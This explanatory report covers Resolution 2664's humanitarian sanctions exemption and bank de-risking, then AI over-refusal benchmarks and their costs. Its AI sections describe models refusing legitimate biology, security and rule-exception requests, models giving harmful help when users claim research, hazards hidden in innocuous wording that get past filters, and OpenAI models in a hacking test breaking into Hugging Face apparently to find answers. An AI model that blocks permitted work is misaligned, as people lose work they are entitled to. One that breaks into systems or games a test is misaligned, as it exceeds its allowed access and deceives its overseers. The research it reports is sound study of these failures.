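Eleven days after the vote, the US Treasury announced in *Treasury Implements Historic Humanitarian Sanctions Exceptions* (2022) that the United States was the first country to implement the resolution. Its sanctions office, OFAC, issued or amended general licences in four categories: official US government business, the official business of certain international organisations, the work of nongovernmental organisations, and trade in food, medicine and medical devices. The licences extend to many sanctions programmes that the United States runs without the UN. The Charity & Security Network noted, when the Treasury published new guidance in 2023, that some of these programmes had previously had no humanitarian exception.

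The older licences for places such as Crimea, Iran and Syria stayed in force with their own conditions, according to OFAC (2022), so the rules still varied between programmes. The new licences generally exclude a transfer if the sender or the bank knows, or has "reason to know", that the intended recipient is a blocked person. That phrase gives a cautious bank grounds to keep asking questions.

Like the 2011 Somalia licence, the new licences left the criminal ban on material support in place (Debarre, 2024, *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions*). Canada went further than the United States by adding a humanitarian exemption to its counterterrorism law. By November 2024, the European Union had exemptions in 34 of its 41 sanctions regimes, and 31 of those exemptions copied the resolution word for word. Britain implemented the resolution for UN sanctions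 but had no equivalent exemption covering all its own sanctions.

### Why the Council made the exemption indefinite

In 2022 Council members argued most over whether the exemption should cover the sanctions on ISIL and al-Qaida. China, France, India, Kenya and Russia all had concerns about this. India's representative warned that terrorist groups were "reincarnating themselves as humanitarian organizations" to evade sanctions. As a compromise, the Council applied the exemption to those sanctions for only two years unless members voted to extend it.

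The list named more than 260 people and almost 90 entities in thirty countries, including Syria, Yemen and Afghanistan. Even while the exemption was in force, its time limit made it less useful, because banks and governments had less reason to rewrite their procedures for a rule that might soon disappear. One aid group told Debarre that its contract with a supplier for a future water project in Syria depended on the exemption. Lewis, Kapoor and Modirzadeh warned in *Res. 2664 and Counterterrorism Measures* (2024) that the legal framework would "fracture" if the exemption lapsed. An aid group in Yemen or Iraq, for example, could then have been protected under one set of UN sanctions but not another.

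On 6 December 2024 the Council unanimously passed Resolution 2761, which removed the time limit. Global Observatory's *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (2024) gives three reasons for the change: several governments had implemented the 2022 resolution and gone beyond it, aid groups had documented benefits, and nobody had reported evidence of abuse. Only Russia seems to have pressed for another two-year limit. India, the only country to abstain in 2022, had left the Council by then.

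The United States and Switzerland, which drafted the text, also made some concessions. Aid groups must now use reasonable efforts to "eliminate or in any event minimize" benefits to listed groups, while the earlier resolution said only "minimize". The UN's relief chief must report on how aid affects the people who receive it, a requirement France proposed. The resolution also mentions reported cases in which ISIL, al-Qaida and their affiliates used nonprofits as fronts. The exemption has lasted since then, and the Council reaffirmed Resolution 2664 when it later renewed its sanctions on Haiti, in a text reprinted in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, 2026).

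### What became easier

The clearest gain from Resolution 2664 is that aid groups can pay ordinary local taxes without violating UN sanctions. In Yemen and north-west Syria, an organisation with an office and staff had to pay utility taxes, income tax and social security to authorities controlled by listed groups. Before the resolution, each payment might have breached a UN asset freeze. Even after it, American criminal law still worried anyone in Syria who was subject to it.

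Debarre collected other examples from interviews and roundtables. Money-transfer companies in Libya and north-west Syria began accepting aid groups they had previously turned away. One organisation could help people in parts of northern Mali held by an al-Qaida affiliate. Some donors became more willing to fund work in territory controlled by listed groups, and some development donors stopped requiring aid groups to screen final recipients. Debarre also credits the earlier exemption for Afghanistan with enabling an ICRC programme that supported 33 hospitals serving 26 million people.

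In one case the exemption clearly helped to change a bank's decision. The bank had withheld an organisation's payments for work in Yemen. It released the money after the organisation's staff met the bank's head of compliance and presented the resolution and the American licences. *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the meeting, and Debarre appears to describe the same case. The organisation had to know the law, get a meeting and persuade the bank, which a small charity would find much harder.

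Most of these accounts come from unnamed aid officials, and Debarre concedes that the effects are hard to demonstrate. The one figure that appears repeatedly comes from the Norwegian Refugee Council, a large aid organisation, which saw 40% fewer bank investigations of its payments in the months after the Security Council adopted the resolution. By November 2023, however, the organisation was reporting a 300% increase in de-risking.

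The two figures may well count different things. Debarre applies the 40% to investigations of payments, while the CSIS commentary applies it to de-risking, and neither gives the underlying numbers. If both figures did count the same thing, and the increase started from the lower level, 100 investigations would have fallen to 60 and then risen to 240. CSIS links the later increase to outbreaks of conflict, and November 2023 was the month after Hamas's attack on Israel. The exemption had not changed between the two dates, so the reversal suggests that banks' fear of a new crisis can outweigh the reassurance they get from the law.

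### Why banks still refuse

Two later surveys asked nonprofits whether they had noticed a difference. *Financial access challenges specific to non-profit organisations, notably local and faith-based organisations* (Spencer and Alderson, 2025) reports one that aid networks circulated in October 2024. About 80% of respondents knew of Resolution 2664, but only 10% had noticed any change in how hard it was to transfer money, and more than half were unsure whether the resolution had affected their work. The survey had only 23 respondents, so 10% is about two organisations.

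Charity & Security Network's *Shadow Report Submission to Financial Action Task Force* includes the second survey, from November and December 2025, in which the network asked American nonprofits how their access to banks had changed since 2016. Of the 20 that replied, three said access had improved because of the Treasury's new licences and guidance, seven had seen no change, and ten were unsure. Both surveys are tiny and come from networks that campaign for easier access, so neither can give a reliable rate. But campaigners who wanted to defend the exemption in 2024 had good reason to publicise improvements, and their members reported few.

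Ignorance of the law explains some of the refusals. Financial institutions consulted for the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Recommendations to address derisking of humanitarian transfers* cited low awareness and a lack of clear procedures for humanitarian payments. The Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *UN Security Council Adopts Humanitarian Carve-Out* summarises a study for the Dutch foreign ministry that attributed the problem to inconsistent implementation, especially by banks. One organisation told Debarre that the 2010 Somalia exemption had only recently changed behaviour as intended. If that delay is typical, a survey two or three years after Resolution 2664 would miss much of its effect.

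Even with better information, banks would still have reasons to refuse payments. In a 2023 strategy paper, the US Treasury identified profitability as the main cause of de-risking, and an exemption does not make a small transfer to Yemen more profitable. Rules against money laundering also still apply. They have no humanitarian exemption, and the examiners who check compliance with them can criticise a bank for a payment that sanctions law allows.

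The Charity & Security Network also surveyed eleven funders and financial companies, only four of them commercial banks. Seven thought regulators' expectations about nonprofits were excessive. One complained that examiners still questioned the source of a charity's money when most of it came from the US government. Within the previous three years, five had declined to open new accounts for nonprofits or to start new funding relationships.

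An international transfer may also pass through several banks, and any of them can stop it. The sending bank knows the charity, but the correspondent banks between it and the recipient's bank usually don't. One American nonprofit in the 2025 survey moved to a regional bank and still could not send dollars abroad, because its transfers stopped in New York and came back. Correspondent banks also kept blocking transfers to Afghanistan despite two UN exemptions. The Citizens Organisation for Advocacy and Resilience, an Afghan aid group, told Spencer and Alderson's meeting that significant delays still affected its "lifesaving projects". Where it could not receive money directly, it had arranged for money-service companies to collect the donor's payment in a third country, but some donors had withdrawn their consent to this.

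Muslim charities have had particular trouble with banks. In a survey by the Muslim Charities Forum, a British network, 68% of the charities that responded had difficulty opening accounts and 42% had at some point lost banking services completely. Devex's *Debanking has spurred armed groups to storm charities, says new report* quotes an account of people coming to a charity's field offices and demanding payment at gunpoint. The survey does not separate the years before the exemption from those after it. According to the survey, some banks' software flags a payment when words such as "Islamic" appear alongside the name of a high-risk country, a cause of difficulty that no exemption addresses.

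Two and a half years after Resolution 2664, the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Overcoming derisking of humanitarian payment channels to regions impacted by sanctions* (June 2025) still called de-risking an "increasingly prominent challenge". Some governments and banking associations have tried to change what banks do as well as what the law permits. Belgium gives registered nonprofits a legal right to a basic bank account. In the Netherlands, the banking association published a common standard for nonprofit customers, and banks then lowered the risk ratings of many of them. Debarre suggests "safe harbours", in which a government promises not to pursue a bank for certain humanitarian payments and to reduce the penalty for an accidental breach. These measures seem better suited to the remaining problem than another exemption, although nobody has yet published a comparison of their results.

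### The claim that nobody has reported diversion

Debarre writes that there has been "no reported evidence" that Resolution 2664 led to the diversion of aid to listed people or groups, an observation she attributes to humanitarian organisations, governments and UN sanctions experts. The 2024 Global Observatory article she co-wrote repeats the claim, and CSIS makes a similar one. These are not independent findings. Ireland and the United States led the negotiations on the resolution, Ireland funded Debarre's paper, and USAID supported the CSIS commentary. All three pieces were published while their authors were arguing for the exemption or explaining its renewal. That doesn't make the claim false, but none of the pieces describes a systematic search for diversion.

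The claim is also narrower than it sounds, because Debarre defines diversion as interference, theft or damage that keeps aid from its intended recipients. She treats taxes and fees that an aid group cannot avoid separately, as "incidental benefits", and says there is no evidence of a "significant increase" in those. The distinction is reasonable, since a payroll tax is different from a stolen truck of flour. But the fungibility argument applies to both, so someone worried about terrorist finance will want to know the total of the two.

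It is also unclear what the later payments could be compared with. Debarre describes the earlier attitude among aid groups as "don't ask, don't tell". Organisations had good reason not to publicise tax payments that might have broken the law. More openness after 2022 could make incidental benefits appear to rise even if they stayed the same, and a real rise would be hard to detect without earlier figures.

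The Council did tell its monitoring team for al-Qaida and the Taliban to collect information on possible diversion, as an earlier article in the Global Observatory explains. The UN's relief chief also briefs the sanctions committees, but relies on aid groups for much of the information. ICVA's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2664* (2025), guidance from an international network of aid groups, covers the potential risks to organisations that contribute. Reporting a loss may help the UN understand the problem, but it may also frighten the organisation's donors and bank. Governments with intelligence services risked less by speaking up, and Russia in particular wanted tighter conditions. Their failure to produce a public case before the 2024 vote is probably the best evidence for Debarre's claim.

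Investigations in Somalia reported extensive diversion of aid that did not feature in that debate. In March 2010, the same month the Council created the Somalia exemption, its monitors published an estimate that up to half of the World Food Programme's food there was diverted. They estimated that local partners and WFP staff took about 30% of the food, transport contractors 10%, and the armed group in control of the area 5 to 10%. The WFP disputed the estimate, which relied heavily on interviews.

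A confidential UN investigation in 2023, which Reuters reported that September, found aid diversion at all 55 sites for displaced people in Somalia where it had gathered data. Landowners, local officials, members of the security forces and aid workers were involved, and some displaced people had to hand over up to half of their cash assistance. The European Commission temporarily suspended its funding for the WFP in the country. The investigation took place after Resolution 2664 took effect, but most of the people it described were not on any UN sanctions list, so its findings and the "no reported evidence" claim can both be true.

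In Afghanistan, the dispute is mostly about which payments count as abuse. SIGAR, the US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, reported in 2024 that US-funded organisations had paid the Taliban-controlled government at least $10.9 million in taxes, fees, duties and utility charges since August 2021. SIGAR thought the true total was much higher, because UN agencies had not supplied figures for their subcontractors. Critics of aid treat the sum as money for the Taliban, but American licences permitted such payments, and under Debarre's definitions they are incidental benefits.

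In August 2025, SIGAR made the more serious charge, based on nearly 90 interviews, that the Taliban used their power, including force, to direct aid to the people and places they favoured. This is diversion under any definition, and by a group under UN sanctions. The interviews cannot show how much aid was lost or whether the exemption increased the losses. The Taliban controlled the country and could have pressured any organisation working there, with or without an exemption.

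The claim that the exemptions caused no reported diversion still holds literally, but it provides little information about how much aid goes missing. The 2010 estimate for Somalia covered aid delivered before that country's exemption existed, so exemptions cannot have created the problem there. It is still unclear whether they have made it worse, and finding out would require figures from before 2022 that many aid groups had legal reasons not to keep.

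## How often do AI models refuse legitimate requests?

Published refusal rates for legitimate requests range from almost zero to more than 90%, depending on the model and the request. Nearly all models answer general questions about biology. Several of the most heavily safeguarded models refuse a third or more of requests for detailed help with routine protein design, yet they also comply with some dangerous requests that are worded innocuously.

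### How researchers count refusals

A refusal benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that researchers send to many models under the same conditions. The best-known early ones, XSTest with 250 prompts and OR-Bench with 80,000, collected questions that look unsafe but are harmless, such as one about Harry Potter's criminal history. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran six models on ten public prompt collections in August 2026 and found that they answered almost every prompt in the classic over-refusal sets.

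Over-refusal is harder to measure in specialist fields, because researchers first have to decide which requests are legitimate. Some borrow tasks from published studies, since journals have already accepted that kind of work. Others ask experts to write prompts and agree on the labels. Either way, the label depends on who the researchers assume is asking. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026), a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, includes 149 prompts about methods that scientists use legitimately but that others could exploit. Refusing these prompts counts as correct, because the assumed user is an unverified member of the public. The benchmark would therefore score a refusal as a success even if a virologist who sent the same prompt would call it over-refusal.

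Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. A model may decline outright, answer an easier question than the one asked, or help while leaving out an important step. Most teams have other AI models read the answers and vote. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sorted answers into five levels, from full compliance to no usable response. Across all models and prompts, 30.2% of answers were direct or indirect refusals. Including partial and unusable answers would have raised the figure to 47.3%. Marshall and colleagues counted any substantive answer as compliance, even if it was incomplete or came with warnings.

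A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of legitimate requests. Researchers therefore add controls, prompts that any careful model should refuse. RefusalBench has 15 of them, each asking for usable help towards a plainly harmful goal, with no medical or protective reason. Eight of the 19 models refused these at least 95% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts. These three also refused almost no legitimate research, but because they refused so little overall, this is not evidence of good judgement.

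### Biology

RefusalBench consists of 47 sets of three prompts about protein design and related computing tasks. The prompts in each set differ only in their target. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to EGFR, a human protein, in the first prompt, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the second, and to a toxin from *Staphylococcus aureus* in the third. Weidener and colleagues called these tiers benign, borderline and dual-use, and assigned targets to them using public databases and official lists of dangerous organisms. In May 2026 they sent each of the 141 prompts to every model five times.

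Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. These rates combine requests about human proteins with requests about regulated toxins, so the benign tier is a better measure of over-refusal. Kimi refused 91.5% of benign prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Three other Claude models refused about a third, and the remaining thirteen models refused 6% or less.

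Refusal rates varied widely by task. Anthropic's four models together refused 10% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of benign requests to design an enzyme. They refused every request to make a protein more stable, but that category had only three benign prompts.

Anthropic's models also became stricter. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of benign prompts and Opus 4.7 refused more than twice that share, but both refused every dual-use prompt. On this test, the newer model refused many more legitimate requests with no measurable gain in security. Opus 4.7 may have been harder to trick, but Weidener and colleagues did not test this. Nearly all of the Anthropic refusals cited safety policy in what looked like a few standard forms, which suggests that a safety classifier produced most of them rather than the model's own reasoning.

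Weidener and colleagues measured how well each model distinguishes dual-use prompts from benign ones by subtracting its refusal rate on benign prompts from its refusal rate on dual-use prompts. This difference, called Youden's J, is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both at the same rate. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest at 0.787, while Opus 4.7 scored 0.234 and Kimi 0.038.

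The ranking shows that a high refusal rate isn't the same as good judgement, but the dual-use prompts still describe legitimate research, so the score rewards a model for refusing scientists who work on toxins and dangerous pathogens. If the 15 plainly harmful controls replace the dual-use prompts, the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from 0.132 to 0.922. Gemini refused 96% of the controls and only 3.8% of the benign prompts, which is close to what most people would want. Grok refused slightly more of the controls and slightly fewer of the benign prompts.

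Over-refusal was less common in tests using BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts written by fifteen experts with doctorates. Models should refuse 398 high-risk prompts when they come from the general public, including the 149 on exploitable research methods, and should answer the other 144. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models, ten times on each prompt. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were Anthropic's stricter models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 23.7%, mostly prompts that touched on a risky subject without asking for anything dangerous. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls over-refusal of legitimate science a "minority failure mode" for most general-access models.

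The two benchmarks tested several of the same models within a few months of each other, and the results are hard to reconcile.

| Model | RefusalBench: benign prompts refused | RefusalBench: controls refused | BioTIER: harmless prompts refused | BioTIER: high-risk prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 21.3% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 23.7% | 96.4% |
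| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 100% | about 2% or less | 67.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 100% | 2–5% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 96.0% | about 2% or less | 45.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 100% | about 2% or less | under 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 1.3% | about 2% or less | under 30% |

GPT-5.5 refused more than half of the benign prompts in RefusalBench but almost none of those in BioTIER. The content of the prompts probably explains much of the gap. RefusalBench's benign prompts ask for a working plan, while BioTIER's are generally short and conceptual. The same model could therefore refuse an engineer who wants to use a technique much more often than a student who wants to understand it.

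Kimi's results are stranger because it refused nearly every request about human proteins in RefusalBench but fewer than 30% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts, many of which a cautious model should be far more likely to refuse. One possible explanation is that the two teams reached Kimi through different services. Weidener and colleagues counted a block by an intermediary's filter as a refusal, so their figure may partly reflect the filter rather than the model. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the 94.6% at the top of the RefusalBench range deserves little weight.

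Across BioTIER, models that refused more of the dangerous prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. But when Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, its refusals of high-risk prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered had changed by no more than about two percentage points. SecureBio concludes that a model can become safer without over-refusing. That seems right for conceptual questions, but nobody has published a repeat of RefusalBench on the newer version, so it is unknown whether Google's change also blocked more protein engineers.

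### Wording and hazard

A safety classifier that recognised danger would refuse a harmful task even if it was described in innocuous words, and would permit a harmless one full of alarming words. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents, which are models that can open files and run software to complete a task. They wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research. In one, the agent must propose small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. They also wrote 46 fictional "Red-Team" tasks that look like ordinary laboratory work but conceal a hazard, usually in attached data the agent must analyse.

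Researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of routine scientific tasks and 1% to 62% of tasks that concealed a hazard, so even the strictest let through more than a third of the hazardous tasks. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks at a higher rate than hazardous ones.

Most of the refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model could reason about the task. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge whether a task should go ahead, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught 14.5% to 19.6% of the concealed hazards, compared with 13% when they were told to do the work. The improvement is small, and the filters left few runs to measure it with.

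Wintermute and colleagues argue that refusals depend on the surface wording of a request. They point out that systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. That is weak evidence for their explanation, since the same correlation would appear if some providers blocked more of everything. It is better evidence that systems refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, but the design of the test contributed to that difference. The routine tasks were generally rich in words such as "pathogen", while the researchers wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning terms. The result shows that careful wording can defeat these filters, but not how often dangerous users word their requests carefully.

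Some models can detect a disguised malicious purpose. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of what AI agents can do in biology, the researchers concealed the malicious aim of one task, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still refused it every time. The two Claude models also refused more than half of the attempts at another task, on designing DNA fragments, so their refusals of the disguised task may be partly due to general strictness.

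*Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial model, describes sending lists of digits to Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's system refused some of these requests as cybersecurity risks. It refused none of them when the researchers wrote forty digits compactly, but 44% when they put spaces between the same digits, although the request was no more dangerous.

Still, the filters respond to more than single words. In RefusalBench, Anthropic's models refused 35% of borderline requests for code to handle data about dangerous pathogens, but every borderline request for the other seven kinds of task, even though all of these prompts named organisms from the same risk tier. Anthropic may have decided that writing analysis code is further from causing harm than designing a protein, or the classifier may have learned the difference from its training examples without anyone intending it.

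### Security work and claims of permission

The best evidence from cybersecurity comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, where student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges in which students had asked AI models for help. Every request was legitimate, because the competition authorised the work. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

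Campbell and colleagues then searched the prompts for eleven terms that attackers and defenders share, such as "exploit" and "payload". The models refused 30.5% of prompts with one of these terms and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weak points before an attacker finds them) and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. They refused no requests to analyse logs, a task that requires few of the terms attackers use.

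The prompts with and without these terms were different requests from different moments in the competition, although Campbell and colleagues describe them as equivalent in meaning. A prompt that mentions a payload may be asking for something riskier. The terms alone were also poor predictors of refusal. The researchers trained one program to predict refusals from a prompt's overall meaning, and it scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another program, which used the attack terms and claims of permission, scored 0.57. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones in general, and attack terms were one source of the resemblance.

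The models refused more often when students said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition or contained a phrase such as "blue team", the usual name for defenders, compared with 11.6% of other prompts. For prompts with both an attack term and a claim of permission, the rate was 50%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with people who lie to get around safeguards.

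The direction of this result is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The published percentages imply that only about ten prompts had both an attack term and a claim of permission, so the 50% figure means roughly five refusals. Students may also have been more likely to mention their permission when they knew a request sounded bad. In a follow-up test meant to address this problem, the claims were removed and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But only prompts that a model had already refused appear to have been reworded. In that case the rate could only stay the same or fall, and some of the drop may be chance, since models don't always give the same answer twice.

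The counting method was also crude. A program searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm unable to", and a check against human readers showed that it overcounted refusals. All three models date from 2024.

Newer models from Anthropic still refuse some harmless technical requests. *GlobeBench* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to safety, measures how well models can simulate an environment in text. Of the 20 models it covers, only the four from Anthropic refused any items. Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of the items and Opus 5 refused 64%, while their successors, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, each refused about 41%. Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 items about code but only 11 of 334 about games. Anthropic's cyber safeguards, which are meant to stop activities such as malware development, blocked some of these simulations.

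Weidener and colleagues also tested stated credentials in biology, telling five models that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work at a regulated institution. The two Claude models among them still refused every borderline and dual-use prompt. The claim neither increased nor reduced their refusals.

Models can also give a user's claims too much weight. In a July 2026 pilot on terrorism, 27 models received requests for help with attacks and related activities. Around a third of the nearly 2,500 answers gave real assistance beyond what a web search would provide. Someone had deliberately removed the safeguards from two of the models, but two were too few to account for most of these answers. Models complied with 17% of requests when the stated purpose was to cause harm, and with 42% when the stated purpose of the same requests was research. Fifteen percent of all answers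 opened with a warning and then supplied the dangerous content, which makes refusals harder to count.

These results are a serious problem for any exemption that relies on what users say about themselves. Under Anthropic's exemption for authorised security research, a tester who explains that she has permission may gain nothing or look more suspicious. A terrorist who claims to be a researcher may get more help. Giving such claims less weight would stop some liars but make the exemption useless to honest users. To make the exemption work, a provider needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified account or a record of the contract.

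### Rules that deserve an exception

Over-refusal also occurs outside technical fields. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, studied requests for help in getting round a rule that is unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that ought to have an exception in the user's case. Their examples include a journalist under authoritarian censorship and cases involving employers, landlords and housing associations. They had an AI model write 1,290 requests, including a control group in which the rule was fair. Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person could defend the rule. They then collected answers from 18 model versions from seven families.

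The models failed to help with 75.4% of the requests about bad rules, compared with 95.8% of those about fair rules. The need for dangerous knowledge, such as how to get past a security system, can explain only some of the refusals. When Pattison and colleagues looked only at requests that needed no such knowledge, the models still failed to help 59.6% of the time.

The models differed much as they did in biology. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the requests about bad rules, but also with a third of those about fair ones, so it was more permissive but not much better at telling the two apart. The GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8% of the requests about bad rules.

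In more than half of their answers, the models discussed whether the rule should be followed, but they often still declined to help. Human reviewers thought the automated judge had overcounted such discussion, so the true share is probably lower. Even so, some models could apparently recognise a good reason for an exception without acting on it.

The 75.4% figure should be interpreted cautiously because it includes answers that offered sympathy, general information or a legal alternative. For someone facing an unfair eviction, advice on how to appeal may be better than advice on how to evade the rule. The user's account was also true by design in the test, whereas in practice a model has only one side of the dispute, and the landlord's account might differ. Many of these refusals would therefore be reasonable in practice. Refusals are hardest to justify when the request is harmless and the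 rule is obviously absurd, and the study suggests that models refuse many of those requests too.

### From test prompts to real use

These rates don't measure how often providers block ordinary requests. Researchers choose prompts near the line between safe and dangerous because that is where models differ. Even if Opus 4.7 refuses 76.6% of benign protein-design prompts, it may answer nearly everything a typical biologist asks, though it may often refuse one who designs proteins for a living. The competition data come closest to real use, but students under attack in a competition ask unusual questions. To estimate a general rate, researchers would need a random sample of a provider's traffic and a way to judge which requests were legitimate.

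Results also depend on how researchers connect to a model. In GlobeBench, every refused request went unanswered because no fallback took over, though one might have in Anthropic's own app. Benchmarks can therefore overstate how often ordinary users get no answer. They can also understate the problem for automated work, where a single refusal may stop a long series of steps.

A refusal rate also does not measure how much users lose when a model refuses. A benchmark gives the same weight to a blocked textbook question, which the user can look up in a minute, as to a blocked analysis that has no easy substitute. Marshall and colleagues list how much refusals actually harm scientists among the questions they still have to study.

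The figures also go out of date quickly. Besides Gemini, Marshall and colleagues retested three models in July 2026, weeks after the first run. GPT-5.5's refusals of high-risk prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Only Claude Opus 4.8's rate held steady. The model names stayed the same, so users would have had no obvious sign of the change. When the researchers repeated some digit tests in November, the strange refusals of spaced digits did not recur.

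Ranks are also hard to compare across dates. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), a new model called Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts and came second among 13 models. More than a dozen models in Marshall and colleagues' larger panel had scored above 64.6%.

The three main biology benchmarks include no Claude model newer than Opus 4.8. They leave out Fable 5, which had a very wide safety margin at launch, and Opus 5.5, which refused Joshua Quick's question. Scientists' complaints in the second half of 2026 are mostly about models without comparable biology figures. GlobeBench suggests that Anthropic has reduced over-refusal in technical work since Fable 5, but a model that blocks two-fifths of a harmless test still needs to improve considerably.

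## What does a wrongful refusal cost, and why do providers accept the cost?

A wrongful refusal can make a user spend a minute rephrasing or, at worst, give up a line of research, and the provider bears little of that loss. A harmful answer can bring the provider bad press or, as in June 2026, a government order that takes its best models off the market. Providers therefore have a reason to refuse more than the public would want, although for the very worst harms they may have a reason to refuse too little.

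### What users do after a refusal

The cleanest way to measure the effect of refusals would be for a provider to refuse some risky requests at random and answer the rest, but it would then be deliberately answering requests it considers dangerous. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used existing chat logs instead. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. For example, ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo began with the same request for a cartoon episode in which one character hypnotises another. The model refused nine times and complied once. If chance alone determined which users were refused, any difference between what refused users and other users did next should be due to the refusal.

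Few prompts match exactly, so Kireyev converted each opening prompt into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning and added a risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool. Kireyev then used both in a statistical model to estimate how likely each refused user would have been to continue after an answer. Continuing means sending another message in the same conversation. The logs contain 354,127 conversations with 15 models from April 2023 to July 2025, so they predate the classifiers and fallbacks around Claude Fable 5.

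Thirteen combinations of a model and a user group had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the share of users who wrote again by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Many users stop after one answer anyway, so the relative drops are larger. Figures in Kireyev's error analysis imply that refused users in the seven combinations were roughly a quarter to a half less likely to continue than if they had received an answer.

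People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whether or not the model refuses, so a simple comparison of refused and answered users would have been misleading. For Koala-13b, an early open model, the raw gap between the two groups was 21 points, and the adjustment reduced it to 3.

Users who stay after a refusal may also be dissatisfied. Across the thirteen groups, 58% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried a jailbreak, a trick for getting round the safeguards. Refusal seemed to increase use in only one group, though the increase was not statistically clear, and 41% of the follow-up messages in that group were empty. Sending an empty message made the model try again, and it often then produced what it had just refused. Kireyev concludes that his estimates understate the loss of satisfied use, and he is probably right.

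Kireyev did not separate wrongful refusals from justified ones, which is the harder problem for anyone studying over-refusal. He kept only prompts that the moderation tool gave some risk score, and the examples he prints are mostly violent fiction, insults, role play and jailbreak templates. A biologist who is refused help with an enzyme may behave quite differently. The users also came from free research sites that attract enthusiasts and testers. The effect varied even for the same version of GPT-4o, which lost 7.6 points of continued use per refusal in ordinary traffic and 2.9 points in a sample chosen for riskier prompts. Someone who leaves a chat may also return the next day, so these figures don't measure the share of customers a provider loses.

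The method also stops working where refusals are most common. One version of Llama 2 refused 68% of risky prompts, which left too few answered conversations for a precise comparison. Fable 5 blocked almost all of biology at launch, so it would have left nearly no answered conversations to compare.

### Work that users lost

The best-documented case of blocked work comes from cybersecurity. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers. Forlini (2026), in Fortune, reported that the intruder had carried out "tens of thousands of automated actions". Hugging Face's security staff turned to commercial AI models for help reconstructing these actions from their logs.

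When Hugging Face's team tried to use AI models to analyze a security incident, the models' safeguards blocked them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weights model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. With its help, they did in hours what would usually take days.

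Hugging Face seems to have lost only some time, though during a live attack. The switch even had an advantage, because the attack data and the stolen credentials in it never left the company's own systems. But Hugging Face is an AI company with the hardware and staff to run a large model at short notice. A hospital under the same attack would probably have had to work through the logs by hand. The harm from a refusal depends on the user's next-best option, and the people with the worst options rarely publish incident reports.

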